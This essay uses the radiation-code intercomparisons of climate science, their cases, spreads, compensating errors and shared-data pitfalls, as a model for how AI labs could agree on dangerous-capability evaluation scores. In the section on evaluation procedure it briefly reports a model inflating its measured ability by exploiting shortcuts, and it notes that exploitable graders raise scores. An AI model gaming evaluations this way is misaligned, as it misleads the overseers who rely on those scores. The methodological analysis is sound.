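# Radiative-transfer code intercomparisons as a model for agreement between AI labs on dangerous-capability evaluations

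## What radiation codes and dangerous-capability evaluations measure

Radiative transfer is the passage of sunlight and heat radiation through a medium such as air, which absorbs, emits and scatters them. A radiation code is a program that computes this for the atmosphere, and every weather and climate model needs one. Since the 1980s, the groups that write these codes have held intercomparisons, in which each group runs its own code on the same cases and the organisers publish how much the results differ.

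AI companies and government institutes now have a similar measurement problem. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can help with or carry out serious harm, such as a cyberattack or work on biological weapons. The scores influence how much protection a company puts around a model and whether it releases the model. Two organisations can test the same model and get different scores, and outsiders often cannot repeat either test. Comparing results publicly, as the radiation community does, might help, but how much of that practice carries over depends on what each field measures.

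### Flux and heating rate

The basic output of a radiation code is flux, the radiant energy that crosses a horizontal surface, in watts per square metre. The code computes the upward and downward flux at each height, and the net flux is the upward minus the downward. The heights that matter most for climate are the ground, the top of the atmosphere, and the tropopause, which separates the lower atmosphere from the stratosphere.

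The heating rate follows from the way net flux changes with height. If more energy leaves a layer of air through its top than enters through its bottom, the layer cools:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -\frac{1}{\rho\, c_p}\,\frac{\partial F_{\text{net}}}{\partial z}$$

where $T$ is temperature, $t$ time, $z$ height, $\rho$ the density of the air and $c_p$ its heat capacity. A layer 100 hectopascals thick, about a tenth of the atmosphere by weight, holds roughly 1,020 kilograms of air above each square metre. If the net flux is 20 watts per square metre larger at its top than at its bottom, it cools by about 1.7 degrees a day.

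To see where a flux comes from, take heat radiation under a clear sky and ignore scattering. Every thin slice of air above a given height sends some radiation downward, in an amount that depends on its temperature and on how strongly it absorbs. The air in between absorbs part of that radiation. The downward flux is whatever survives from all the slices, added up over all frequencies. In the notation of Ellingson, Ellis and Fels (1991), in *The Intercomparison of Radiation Codes Used in Climate Models*, lightly simplified:

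$$F^{\downarrow}(z) = -\int_0^{\infty} d\nu \int_z^{z_t} \pi B_\nu(z')\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{T}_\nu(z,z')}{\partial z'}\, dz'$$

Here $\nu$ is frequency, $z_t$ is the effective top of the atmosphere, and $\pi B_\nu(z')$ is the radiation a perfect emitter would give off at the temperature at height $z'$. The transmissivity $\mathcal{T}_\nu(z,z')$ is the fraction of the flux at that frequency that reaches $z$ from $z'$. It shrinks as $z'$ moves farther from $z$, so its derivative is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the flux positive.

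A modeller can easily check any code that solves this equation by giving the whole atmosphere a single temperature. The flux at each frequency then reduces to $\pi B_\nu\,[1-\mathcal{T}_\nu(z,z_t)]$, which the modeller can calculate separately. Ellingson and colleagues called this test trivial but important, and suspected that not everyone ran it.

### Line-by-line models and band models

The integral over frequency is harder than the integral over height, because gases absorb in many narrow spectral lines and absorption jumps almost discontinuously from one frequency to the next. A line-by-line model divides the spectrum into steps of between 0.0001 and 0.01 cm⁻¹ (wavenumber, the reciprocal of wavelength, is the measure of frequency here). At each step it adds up the contributions of the lines, using strengths and shapes from a catalogue based on laboratory work and theory. With steps of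 0.001 cm⁻¹, a heat spectrum 2,500 cm⁻¹ wide takes 2.5 million evaluations for a single path through the air.

That takes too much computation for any climate model. A global grid with one-degree spacing has 64,800 columns of air, and the model has to recompute the radiation in each of them repeatedly through decades of simulated weather. Even with shortcuts, radiation is normally among the parts of an atmospheric model that take the most computing time. *Designing a radiation code to balance flexibility and efficiency* (Pincus and Mlawer, 2017) nevertheless ranks it as the best understood of the processes that such models have to approximate.

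The shortcut is a band model, which averages absorption over intervals of the spectrum. Transmission falls exponentially with optical depth (the amount of gas multiplied by how strongly it absorbs), so the average transmission across a band differs from the transmission calculated from the band's average optical depth. If half of a band has an optical depth of 0.1 and the other half an optical depth of 10, the mean transmission is about 45%, but averaging the optical depths first gives 0.6%. A band model therefore needs to describe how absorption varies within each interval, and the people who build band models have disagreed about which description to use.

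Narrow-band models work with intervals usually below 100 cm⁻¹. Theory does not dictate the width, but comparisons with line-by-line calculations showed that 5 to 20 cm⁻¹ worked best for carbon dioxide and water vapour, and that widths above 100 or below 5 cm⁻¹ often produced large errors. In 1991 Ellingson and colleagues judged narrow-band models generally too slow for three-dimensional climate models. Wide-band models treat a gas's whole absorption band, or even the entire spectrum, at once. Most weather and climate models now use the correlated k-distribution scheme, which sorts the absorption strengths by size so that a jagged curve becomes a smooth one that a few points can represent. It replaces the spectral integral with $N$ calculations, each of which treats the radiation as if it had a single frequency. A larger $N$ improves accuracy and allows a wider range of gas concentrations,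 but takes more computing time (Hogan and Matricardi, 2020, *Evaluating and improving the treatment of gases in radiation schemes*).

This division of labour gave the field a standard for judging fast codes. Pincus and Stevens (2012) write in *Approximation, random error, and the coupling of radiation calculations to dynamical models* that the correct answer to a fully specified problem is known to great accuracy, so the designer of a fast code is mainly trading accuracy against computing time. Ellingson and colleagues were more guarded two decades earlier. Their line-by-line models agreed to within about 1%, while the codes in climate models spread over 10 to 20%, but the line-by-line models shared assumptions, especially about the water-vapour continuum, which is the absorption that remains after a model has counted all the lines. A fast code that matches a line-by-line model probably computes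 its integrals correctly, but the spectroscopy in both may still be wrong.

### From a threat to a company's decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a scenario of harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) outlines the usual process at the Forum's member companies, which are most of the leading Western AI developers. Specialists describe who might do what with a model and how severe the result could be. They then look for the bottlenecks, the steps that now stop most people who would try. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, the evaluation tests whether the model can supply that skill.

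Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that the industry has settled on two main worries about cyberattacks: a model could let people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, or it could carry out an entire attack by itself. The tests are based on these worries. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to solve a security puzzle, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable machine. In a cyber range, it has to work through a simulated network in several stages. Other evaluations use written questions, or a controlled trial in which some people have the model's help and others have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Each question or task is a test item.

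The evaluation procedure is everything that affects the score apart from the model and the test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists many of its parts in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): the wording of prompts, how much reasoning the model may do, the company whose servers run the model, whether its safeguards are on, the number of attempts and the method of grading. Models that act over many steps also need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a failure.

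These choices can outweigh the differences that a test is supposed to detect. A model that solves an item in one attempt out of ten will pass 10% of the time if it gets one attempt, but about 65% of the time if it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts. The limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, also matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber-range evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Grading can change a result as much. METR, an independent evaluator, initially measured GPT-5.4 at the equivalent of tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. That figure dropped to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes that the model had gained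 by exploiting shortcuts.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. A low score is ambiguous because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports present a score as a lower bound when performance is still rising at the largest budget tested.

The last step is to judge from the scores whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a company has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back. As of January 2026, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold covered a model that automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Anthropic's covered one that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. Neither definition includes a score. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies still use judgement to decide what counts as significant,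 and it advises them to consider the cumulative evidence of several evaluations. Two companies could therefore agree on a model's scores and still disagree on whether it had reached the threshold. An intercomparison can address differences in scores, but the threshold decision needs a different kind of agreement.

### Two ways to draw the analogy

One way to apply intercomparison to AI is to give many models the same test, as every public leaderboard does. In climate science, *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) sets a common experiment for weather and climate models built with AI and compares how they behave. This approach produces a ranking or a description of how the models differ, but it doesn't show whether the test would give the same results if another group ran it.

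The other way is to give one model to many evaluators. This compares the measurements, and it is the version that bears on agreement between labs. In a radiation intercomparison, the organisers give every group the same atmospheric profile, a table of temperatures, humidities and gas amounts by height, and each group runs its own code on it. For AI, the model and test items correspond to the profile, the evaluation procedure to the code, and the score to the flux. The organisers have to freeze the exact model version and test items, just as the radiation groups froze the profile. Otherwise, the spread between scores will mix differences in the model or items with differences in method.

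Evaluators should treat the harness differently in the two designs. To rank models, they should use the same harness for all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that the choice of harness affected performance more than anything else on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, so a ranking that mixed harnesses would partly reflect differences between the harnesses. To learn what a model can do at its best, evaluators should fit the harness to the model. Skilled evaluators will do this in different ways, and a comparison of evaluators is meant to expose those differences. The exception is a finished product that comes with its own harness, which should be held fixed along with the model.

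Radiation codes and capability evaluations differ in one way that affects how to interpret a spread of results. A radiation code can err in either direction, and the middle of a cluster of answers is a reasonable first guess at the truth. Weak elicitation, however, only lowers a capability score. If five evaluators find that a model fails a task and a sixth gets it to succeed without cheating, the sixth is right about what the model can do. Other faults, such as leaked answers or exploitable graders, raise scores, so someone has to read the records of the runs to judge whether the highest score is valid.

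### Repeating a result and reproducing it

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for repeating a measurement under the same conditions and under different ones. The international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, and with the measurements made close together in time. Under its *reproducibility condition*, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and the systems may also follow different procedures.

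The distinction that matters for agreement between labs is between repeating a result, which means getting it again with the same procedure regardless of who runs it, and reproducing it, which means getting it with an independent procedure. Running one radiation code on a second computer is a repeat, and it catches problems such as a corrupted input file. When a separately written code computes the same flux from the same profile, the agreement is evidence about the method. An institute that runs a company's test scripts on the company's model changes the staff and location but keeps every flaw in the prompts and the grader. JCGM asks for a statement of which conditions changed and which did not, and such a statement would clear up a good deal of confusion about AI evaluations.

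Even repeating a published test can be difficult. The maintainers of one open-source collection try to match published results to within 5% when they reimplement a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes misses as fairly common, because the original authors often left out settings such as the degree of randomness in the model's output. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports a rerun of three models on fourteen public benchmarks, compared item by item with the official records. On WikiFact, a benchmark of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, and chance variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. Other mismatches had different causes, including a change in the order of rows in the data-processing software. The conditions for this rerun were about the easiest possible, since the items were public and the model replied only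 once to each.

### Earlier proposals

The idea that AI testing should borrow from metrology is several years old. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argued that a benchmark is an instrument and that nobody should report a difference between two systems without showing that the benchmark can resolve it. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a discipline of "model metrology", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included metrology for risk assessment in its research agenda. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) applies the idea in an experiment that separates each of five harmful-response benchmarks into a set of prompts and a scoring method, then runs every set under every method. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls for the conference to enforce standards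 that are now optional, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether third parties replicate their evaluations.

A literature search found no published proposal for a round-robin test of dangerous-capability evaluations, in which evaluators would each test the same model in turn, and no work comparing such evaluations with radiation codes, though either may exist. The closest existing practice is the joint testing that government AI institutes began in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises, the last from July 2025.

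## Codes compared with one another, 1984 to 1991

In the late 1970s Fred Luther, an atmospheric scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noticed that climate models responded very differently to extra carbon dioxide. He wondered how much of the difference came from their radiation codes. His idea led to an American study in 1982 and, a year later, to an international project called the Intercomparison of Radiation Codes in Climate Models (ICRCCM) (Ramaswamy, Schwarzkopf and Liu, 1991, *Preface* to the project's papers). Luther led it with Yves Fouquart, a French specialist in sunlight.

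ICRCCM had a longwave part, for heat radiation, and a shortwave part, for sunlight. The longwave participants met in Frascati, Italy, in August 1984, with 39 sets of results on 37 cases. Discussion there and at a second meeting in 1986 exposed coding errors and outdated spectral data, so the organisers gave everyone about a year to revise their answers and accepted new entries until April 1988. By then Ellingson and colleagues had 41 sets of results from 38 groups, on 55 clear-sky cases. Few groups completed every case, and the number of answers per case ranged from nine to 41.

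### A ladder of cases

The simplest cases were deliberately unrealistic, with one absorbing gas and the same temperature (200, 250 or 300 kelvin) at every height. The next cases kept the single gas but used standard temperature profiles, ranging from the tropics to the subarctic winter. The cases after that used the same profiles with carbon dioxide, water vapour and ozone together. In other cases the organisers changed one thing, either doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million, raising or lowering water vapour by 25%, or switching off the water-vapour continuum. Six further cases added a cloud one kilometre thick, with its top at 2 or 13 kilometres, and varied its water content and droplet size.

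In an atmosphere with a single temperature, the upward flux has a known value that does not depend on the gas. At 250 kelvin, a perfect emitter gives off 221.48 watts per square metre. The ground emits that much, and each layer of air emits exactly as much upward as it absorbs from below, so the upward flux must be 221.48 at every height. With carbon dioxide at 300 parts per million, the median of the submitted values at the top of the atmosphere was 221.48, but the highest and lowest were 6.4 watts per square metre apart. A code that gave the wrong value probably adds up the radiation incorrectly, since poor spectral data cannot explain an error in this case.

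The more realistic cases come in versions with some gases or the continuum left out, which helps a modeller find the source of an error. A single realistic case would show only that the error exists. Suppose a code gives the wrong flux at the ground in the mid-latitude summer profile with all the gases present. If it also fails with water vapour alone, but passes when the continuum is turned off, the modeller should check the continuum. If it passes with each gas alone and fails only when they are together, the error is probably in how it treats overlap, the frequencies at which two gases absorb at once.

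The choice of which output to compare also mattered. In the mid-latitude summer profile, 13 of 36 results for the downward flux at the ground differed from the line-by-line average by more than 6 watts per square metre (about 2%). Only 9 of 39 results differed by that much at the top of the atmosphere, and only six of those came from the 13 codes that had failed at the ground. Ellingson and colleagues had to tighten the tolerance at the top to 1 watt per square metre to catch 12 of the 13, and this also flagged 16 codes that had passed at the ground. They concluded that the downward flux at the ground was the stronger test.

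### Agreement in the longwave

The less detailed codes differed by 10 to 20% in the fluxes themselves and by 30 to 40% in how much the fluxes changed when the amount of a gas changed. Agreement varied a good deal between outputs. For the mid-latitude summer profile with all gases present, the line-by-line flux at the ground was 342 watts per square metre. Of the 22 codes of the type used in climate models, 13 came within 2% of that value and all but one within 6%. Only 60% of such codes came within 6% of the line-by-line result for the difference in net flux between the ground and the tropopause, which determines how fast the lower atmosphere cools overall.

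Luther's original question was about carbon dioxide. In the mid-latitude summer profile, doubling it lowers the net upward flux at the tropopause by 5.6 watts per square metre, and the line-by-line models agreed on this to about 1%. Some band models differed from the line-by-line result by as much as 50%. Of 17 codes used in climate models, six came within 5% of the reference result and one missed it by more than 25%. The close matches are weaker evidence than they look, because developers had tuned some of these codes to line-by-line calculations.

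The 5.6 watts per square metre is a small difference between two large fluxes. At 300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the submitted values for the net flux at the tropopause spanned 32 watts per square metre, more than five times the effect of doubling the concentration. Most codes make nearly the same error before and after the doubling, so most of it cancels in the subtraction. A code can therefore calculate the effect of doubling accurately even when its fluxes are wrong. Two codes came within 10% on the doubling but did very poorly on the fluxes. Of seven wide-band models that did well on the fluxes, only four did well on the doubling.

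The share of band models within 2% of the line-by-line flux at the ground rose from 58% in 1984 to 67% in 1988, but this overstates how much agreement improved. Nine more codes met that standard, but seven of them came from new participants, so most of the gain was due to a change in who took part rather than repairs to existing codes. The overall spread hardly changed. The comparison also wasn't blind, because a report on the Frascati results appeared in 1984 and later entrants could check their answers before submitting them.

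That was not a problem for improving codes. Several major climate centres rewrote parts of their radiation codes during these years, and Ellingson and colleagues thought the project had played a major part in this. But the 1988 figures probably overstate how accurate an unexamined code would be.

### Tracing the outliers

The organisers sent participants a detailed questionnaire about their codes, and Ellingson and colleagues searched the replies for something the outliers had in common. They first looked at the type of band model, which explained little, since every type included at least one code within 5% of the line-by-line result for carbon dioxide. The source of the spectral data also explained little. A code with no continuum agreed well with one that had a continuum when both used the same line data.

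The questionnaire also included a question about whether the developer had tested the accuracy of the integration over height. For the mid-latitude summer profile, every code tested in this way gave a flux at the ground within about 2% of the line-by-line value. Most of the outliers came from developers who had not reported a test.

This integration is easy to get wrong. At frequencies where air absorbs strongly, transmissivity can fall from 1 to 0.0001 across a few tens of metres. The standard profiles gave temperatures only once per kilometre in the lower atmosphere, so developers had to choose how to fill the gaps. Ellingson's narrow-band model was accurate to 0.1% with two well-placed points in each layer, but many developers chose their vertical resolution by trial and error or did not consider it at all. Some may have skipped the test because the climate model around the code had coarse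 layers anyway. Ellingson and colleagues rejected this reason, since a radiation code can add layers for its own calculations.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that untested integration caused the outliers. Only four developers of wide-band models said they had run the test. The analysis also treated a code as untested if its developer had left the question blank or returned no questionnaire, and a few of these codes matched the line-by-line results extremely well. Developers who test one part of a code may also be more careful with the rest. Separating these explanations would have required changing only the vertical integration in an outlying code and running it again.

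After Ellingson and colleagues excluded the outliers, the narrow-band models were within about 2% of the line-by-line results for fluxes at the top and bottom of the atmosphere, and within about 5% for the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Only five wide-band models did as well. Many of the remaining differences were unexplained. Possible causes included the width of the spectral intervals, the continuum, the way line strengths vary with temperature, and the derivation of band parameters from spectral data. Finding the cause of a given difference would have taken a substantial study of each code.

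### Agreement by luck

In the longwave cases, the spread among the codes shrank as the cases became more realistic, although each new gas brings its own errors. The table gives the downward flux at the ground for the mid-latitude summer profile, in watts per square metre, from the results that Ellingson and colleagues tabulated.

| Absorbing gases | Number of results | Median flux | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
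|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide only | 37 | 76.7 | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| Water vapour, lines only | 35 | 268.4 | 17.8 | 74.9 |
| Water vapour, lines and continuum | 36 | 329.3 | 14.1 | 57.6 |
| Carbon dioxide, water vapour and ozone | 39 | 343.4 | 8.2 | 41.9 |

The standard deviation falls by more than half between the second row and the last, although the flux increases. The spread narrows because other absorption masks the differences between the codes, not because the codes had become better at water vapour. Where one gas already makes the air opaque, the flux that reaches the ground depends almost entirely on the temperature of the air just above it, so an error in another gas at the same frequencies has hardly any effect. The continuum has a similar effect because it fills in the gaps between lines where the codes differed most.

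Ellingson and colleagues therefore called the success with all gases present "partly fortuitous". It depends on how the absorption bands happen to overlap in the Earth's present atmosphere. They warned against assuming that the same codes would agree in a very different atmosphere, where a change in the amounts of gas could expose errors that overlap now hides. Climate models are often used to study such atmospheres. The result is also a strong argument for including artificial cases. Without the case of an atmosphere containing only water vapour, the participants would have overestimated how well their codes handled water vapour, even though nobody needs to know the flux through such an atmosphere.

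Thick clouds also hid errors in the codes. For a low cloud with 200 grams of water per square metre, thick enough to act almost as a perfect emitter, 15 codes gave fluxes at the ground within 8 watts per square metre of each other. When the cloud held only 10 grams, the fluxes from eight codes spanned 35 watts per square metre. For thin high clouds, the upward fluxes above the cloud spanned nearly 80. No line-by-line results existed for the cloudy longwave cases, so the organisers could not tell which codes were most accurate.

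### Errors that cancel

Errors can also cancel within a single code. J.-J. Morcrette, one of the participants, had earlier simplified a detailed narrow-band model in cumulative steps. Ellingson and colleagues reprinted his figures for how much each step changed the heat radiation absorbed by the atmosphere. The running totals below, in watts per square metre, come from adding those figures in order.

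| Simplification | Subarctic winter: change | Subarctic winter: total | Tropics: change | Tropics: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 layers instead of 40 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Lower-order vertical integration | −0.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| Cruder integration rule for distant layers | −0.8 | −5.3 | −4.0 | −10.5 |
| Average temperature and humidity within each layer | +4.0 | −1.3 | +5.0 | −5.5 |
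| Simpler shape for spectral lines | −2.5 | −3.8 | −4.5 | −10.0 |
| All lines treated as strong | +6.0 | +2.2 | +7.0 | −3.0 |
| No nitrous oxide or methane | −4.5 | −2.3 | −5.0 | −8.0 |
| Only the main carbon dioxide and ozone bands | −2.0 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −13.0 |

A ninth step, using fewer spectral intervals, increased absorption by an amount that depended on how wide the intervals were to begin with.

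After the fourth step the subarctic total is only −1.3, although two of the steps changed the result by 4. After the sixth, the tropical total is −3.0, although that step alone added 7. If a developer stopped there and then replaced the strong-line shortcut with an accurate treatment, the tropical error would grow from 3 to 10 watts per square metre, and an intercomparison based on this total would show the improved physics as a loss of accuracy.

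The cancellation also varies by location. With all eight simplifications, the error is 4.3 in subarctic winter and 13.0 in the tropics. A developer who checked the code against only the subarctic profile could underestimate its error in the tropics, so there is a practical reason to run several profiles even when the first result looks good.

Something similar happened in codes that climate modellers used for published research. Fels, Kiehl and colleagues (1991), in *Infrared Cooling Rate Calculations in Operational General Circulation Models*, compared codes from three American institutions with a line-by-line model. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton had used one of these codes since 1970. The original version treated the water-vapour continuum crudely, and in the tropical profile it gave a net flux at the ground of 102.4 watts per square metre, compared with a reference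 result of 66.5. A 1984 revision introduced a better continuum, but a coding error made the continuum 62% too weak. The programmers corrected the error a year later.

The faulty version gave 70.0 at the ground and the corrected one 64.0, so the correction helped a little there. But at the top of the atmosphere, the faulty version matched the reference result of 298.3 exactly, and the corrected version was 2.1 too low. Anyone judging the code by that number would have had no reason to look for the mistake, and might have taken the correction for a new mistake.

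Estimates of how doubled carbon dioxide changes the surface flux got worse as the code's treatment of the continuum improved. In mid-latitude summer the reference result was 1.8 watts per square metre. The crude original gave 2.2, the faulty revision 1.0 and the corrected code 0.4. Fels and colleagues found that every version left out a group of weak carbon dioxide bands, which contribute about 0.6 watts per square metre in this profile. The original also overstated the effect of the main band, which offset the omission. Its result was good by accident, and they could tell only because the line-by-line model let them separate the contributions of different frequencies.

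### The shortwave comparison

The shortwave comparison also progressed from simple cases to more complex ones, with more scattering in the complex cases. *Intercomparing Shortwave Radiation Codes for Climate Studies* (Fouquart, Bonnel and Ramaswamy, 1991) lists 57 cases, one of which the organisers cancelled. Thirty involved only absorption, first by water vapour and then with other gases added. The rest included scattering by air molecules, a cloud layer or aerosols (fine particles suspended in the air). Participants submitted 30 sets of results and withdrew some after finding bugs or realising they had misread the instructions. The remaining 26 codes came from 22 participants.

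The table shows the typical difference from the median answer, measured as a root mean square. The ranges cover different profiles, sun angles and surfaces.

| Cases | Downward flux at the ground | Sunlight absorbed by the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour only | 1 to 3% | 6 to 11% |
| All gases, with scattering by air molecules | 1 to 4% | 5 to 10% |
| One cloud layer | 2 to 10% | 6 to 17% |
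| Light aerosol | 1 to 3% | 4 to 5% |
| Heavy aerosol | 18 to 21% | 10 to 13% |

The highest and lowest answers were much farther apart than these figures suggest. The range of fluxes at the ground was about 40% of the median with a thick cloud, and up to 70% with heavy aerosol. Major climate programmes at the time wanted to know the monthly average flux at the ground to within about 10 watts per square metre, but the codes differed by about 50 watts per square metre in the thick-cloud cases.

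Absorption looks worse than the surface flux in most rows because it is calculated by subtracting large fluxes from each other. In mid-latitude summer with a high sun and only water vapour, about 1,010 watts per square metre reach the ground and the air absorbs about 175. An error of 10 watts per square metre is 1% of the surface flux but nearly 6% of the absorption. The same set of codes can therefore look good when judged by surface flux and mediocre when judged by absorption, which is what heats the atmosphere.

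Even the two line-by-line models disagreed at first. In that same case, one calculated absorption of 172.4 watts per square metre and the other 178.2. A follow-up investigation traced the gap to three stretches of the spectrum that one group had left out because they contain little sunlight or absorb weakly. Including them added 7.3 watts per square metre and brought the two models within 2 of each other. Intercomparison is best at finding this kind of fault, where one group makes a specific choice that another does not.

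Fouquart and colleagues isolated the effect of scattering by subtracting each code's result without scattering from its result with scattering. This removed most of the disagreement over water vapour and revealed a systematic fault in codes that divided the spectrum into only a few intervals. Air scatters blue light far more than red, so a single average over a wide interval gives the wrong reflection, especially when the sun is low. The number of intervals had made little difference to absorption by gases alone. The codes with few intervals did worse with clouds, because droplets absorb very differently at different frequencies. In most of the cloud cases, these codes disagreed on whether the cloud increased or decreased total absorption.

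Five of the more detailed codes agreed fairly well on the changes caused by both air molecules and clouds, despite using different methods. Fouquart and colleagues were encouraged that, if they ignored the extreme models and the initial disagreement over water vapour, the rest agreed on the flux at the ground to better than 1%, except with heavy aerosol. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, since the codes that remain after removing outliers will naturally agree. In the heavy aerosol cases, two codes differed from the others by as much as 50%, and one of them was among the five that had agreed earlier, so agreement on the earlier cases had not guaranteed agreement on a harder one.

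Compensating errors appeared in the shortwave as well. Fouquart and colleagues ran a detailed code and added three approximations in turn. In mid-latitude summer, the absorption went from 168.9 to 167.5, then to 163.0, then up to 169.6. In subarctic winter, it was 97.2 both before the approximations and after all three had been added.

### What the codes had in common

Comparing codes can reveal an error only if some codes do not make it. In the shortwave study, for example, five codes took their gas absorption from LOWTRAN, a program developed by the US Air Force. In mid-latitude summer with a high sun, their median absorption was 158.3 watts per square metre. Nine codes that used a different method with the Air Force's catalogue of spectral lines had a median of 168.9, much closer to the line-by-line values of 172.4 and 178.2. Further analysis showed that LOWTRAN underestimated absorption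 at the edges of the bands when sunlight crossed a lot of water vapour.

Comparing the LOWTRAN group's members only with one another would not have revealed this, because they agreed about as well as the other nine did, with a range of 11% of the median against 13%. If every participant had used LOWTRAN, the study would have reported similar agreement around a worse answer. The number of codes that agree is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, unless one also knows how many share data or methods.

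The line-by-line models had a more serious problem of this kind, because researchers judged all the other models against them. Ellingson and colleagues compared two of the main ones, from the Princeton and NASA Goddard laboratories. The two groups integrated over frequency and height differently and made different assumptions about the far edges of the lines, but their cooling rates agreed to within 0.1 degrees a day through most of the atmosphere. This is good evidence that neither group made a large mistake where their methods differed.

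Both models, however, took their line data from versions of the same catalogue and used the same formula for the water-vapour continuum. In that formula, published in 1976, the absorption coefficient $k$ is proportional to the pressure of the water vapour, $e$:

$$k = C(\nu,T)\,e$$

where $C$ depends on the frequency $\nu$ and the temperature $T$. The formula fitted laboratory data between 400 and 1,200 cm⁻¹ and was easy to use, so it had become popular. In 1989 Shepard Clough and his collaborators published an alternative with a second term, proportional to the pressure $p$ of the air:

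$$k = C_s(\nu,T)\,e + C_f(\nu,T)\,p$$

The extra term matters where there is little water vapour but still a fair amount of air. Ellingson and colleagues compared line-by-line cooling rates computed with the two formulas for water vapour alone, and found the largest differences at a pressure of about 200 hectopascals, near the top of the lower atmosphere. The old formula has almost no continuum absorption there, so close agreement at that height between two models that used it would not be evidence that the cooling was right.

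Laboratory work could not easily settle the matter. The continuum is the absorption that the lines don't account for, so each measurement of it depends on an assumption about how far the edges of the lines extend. Applying the results to the atmosphere can also mean extrapolating to pressures and humidities far from those in the experiment. Later field measurements showed that the newer formula also had faults. According to Mlawer and Turner (2016), in *Spectral Radiation Measurements and Analysis in the ARM Program*, its air-pressure term was nearly three times too strong in part of the far infrared.

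Line-by-line calculations were better supported for carbon dioxide, which has no significant continuum and had been measured in the laboratory under conditions close to those in the atmosphere. The Princeton model generally matched these measurements to better than 5%. Ellingson and colleagues therefore accepted line-by-line models as absolute benchmarks only for gases where the models had matched laboratory measurements in this way.

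Instruments at the time could not settle which codes were right. *Calibration of Radiation Codes Used in Climate Models*, by Ellingson, Shen and Warner, notes that pyrgeometers, which measure the flux of heat radiation, had errors as large as the disagreements between codes. The codes also could not be judged by how well climate models reproduced the present climate. Codes differed by 30 to 80 watts per square metre in some cases, and Ellingson and colleagues explained that models still simulated the present climate reasonably well because modellers had heavily tuned them to give the right answer. The tuning had introduced compensating errors on a larger scale, which might not cancel in a warmer climate.

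The longwave participants recommended that nobody accept a radiation code as accurate until its developer had compared it with the line-by-line results. Arking, Ridgway and colleagues (1993), in *Infrared (Clear-Sky) Line-by Line Radiative Fluxes*, later put those results in a public archive, in intervals of 5 or 10 cm⁻¹ so that developers could check each part of the spectrum separately. The participants also called for a field programme to measure heat radiation together with the temperature, humidity and gas amounts that a code needs as input. They wanted the radiation measured at high spectral resolution, because errors at different frequencies can cancel in a total flux.

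## Codes compared with measurements, and the record since

Robert Ellingson and Warren Wiscombe planned the field programme. Wiscombe later told Earthzine, an online magazine about Earth observation, that by 1988 the participants were frustrated that their codes did not agree, and turned to the two of them for a field campaign. More computing power could not resolve the doubts about the spectroscopy that even the line-by-line models shared, though some scientists thought supercomputers, rather than field measurements, would settle the matter.

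### A month in Kansas, then permanent sites

The Spectral Radiance Experiment (SPECTRE) ran for a month in late 1991 in Coffeyville, Kansas. According to *Calibration of Radiation Codes in Climate Models*, by Ellingson, Wiscombe and colleagues, its goal was to close the "loopholes" that had prevented a decisive test of longwave codes against measurements. The biggest loophole was that when a code disagreed with an instrument, its developer could blame unmeasured humidity or aerosol. The SPECTRE team therefore pointed spectrometers straight up to record the incoming heat radiation in fine spectral detail, and used balloons, a laser instrument and air samples to measure the temperatures, water vapour and trace gases that a code needs as input.

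The most successful spectrometer was the Atmospheric Emitted Radiance Interferometer (AERI), built at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The team compared 26 of its clear-sky spectra with a line-by-line model. Between 550 and 1,500 cm⁻¹, the measured flux was on average only 0.4 watts per square metre higher than the calculated flux. The average was this small partly because positive and negative differences cancelled, with the sign depending on humidity. In six of the nine most humid cases the calculated flux was higher, and the team suspected that the water-vapour continuum was the cause.

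SPECTRE also gave the first field evidence on the two continuum formulas that had divided the line-by-line modellers. In the most humid cases, the continuum in Shepard Clough's program matched the spectra better than the 1976 formula in the main ICRCCM reference models. The drier cases did not show which formula was better, because the instrument's error was larger than the radiation being measured.

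When Ellingson and colleagues ran climate-model codes on the same 26 cases, several underestimated the downward flux at the ground, some by more than 15 watts per square metre, or about 5%. One code, from the US National Meteorological Center, stayed within 5 watts per square metre. Yet every code accounted for about 99% of the variation in flux from case to case. Their errors were mostly constant offsets, so the codes would all have looked equally good if judged by correlation with the measurements.

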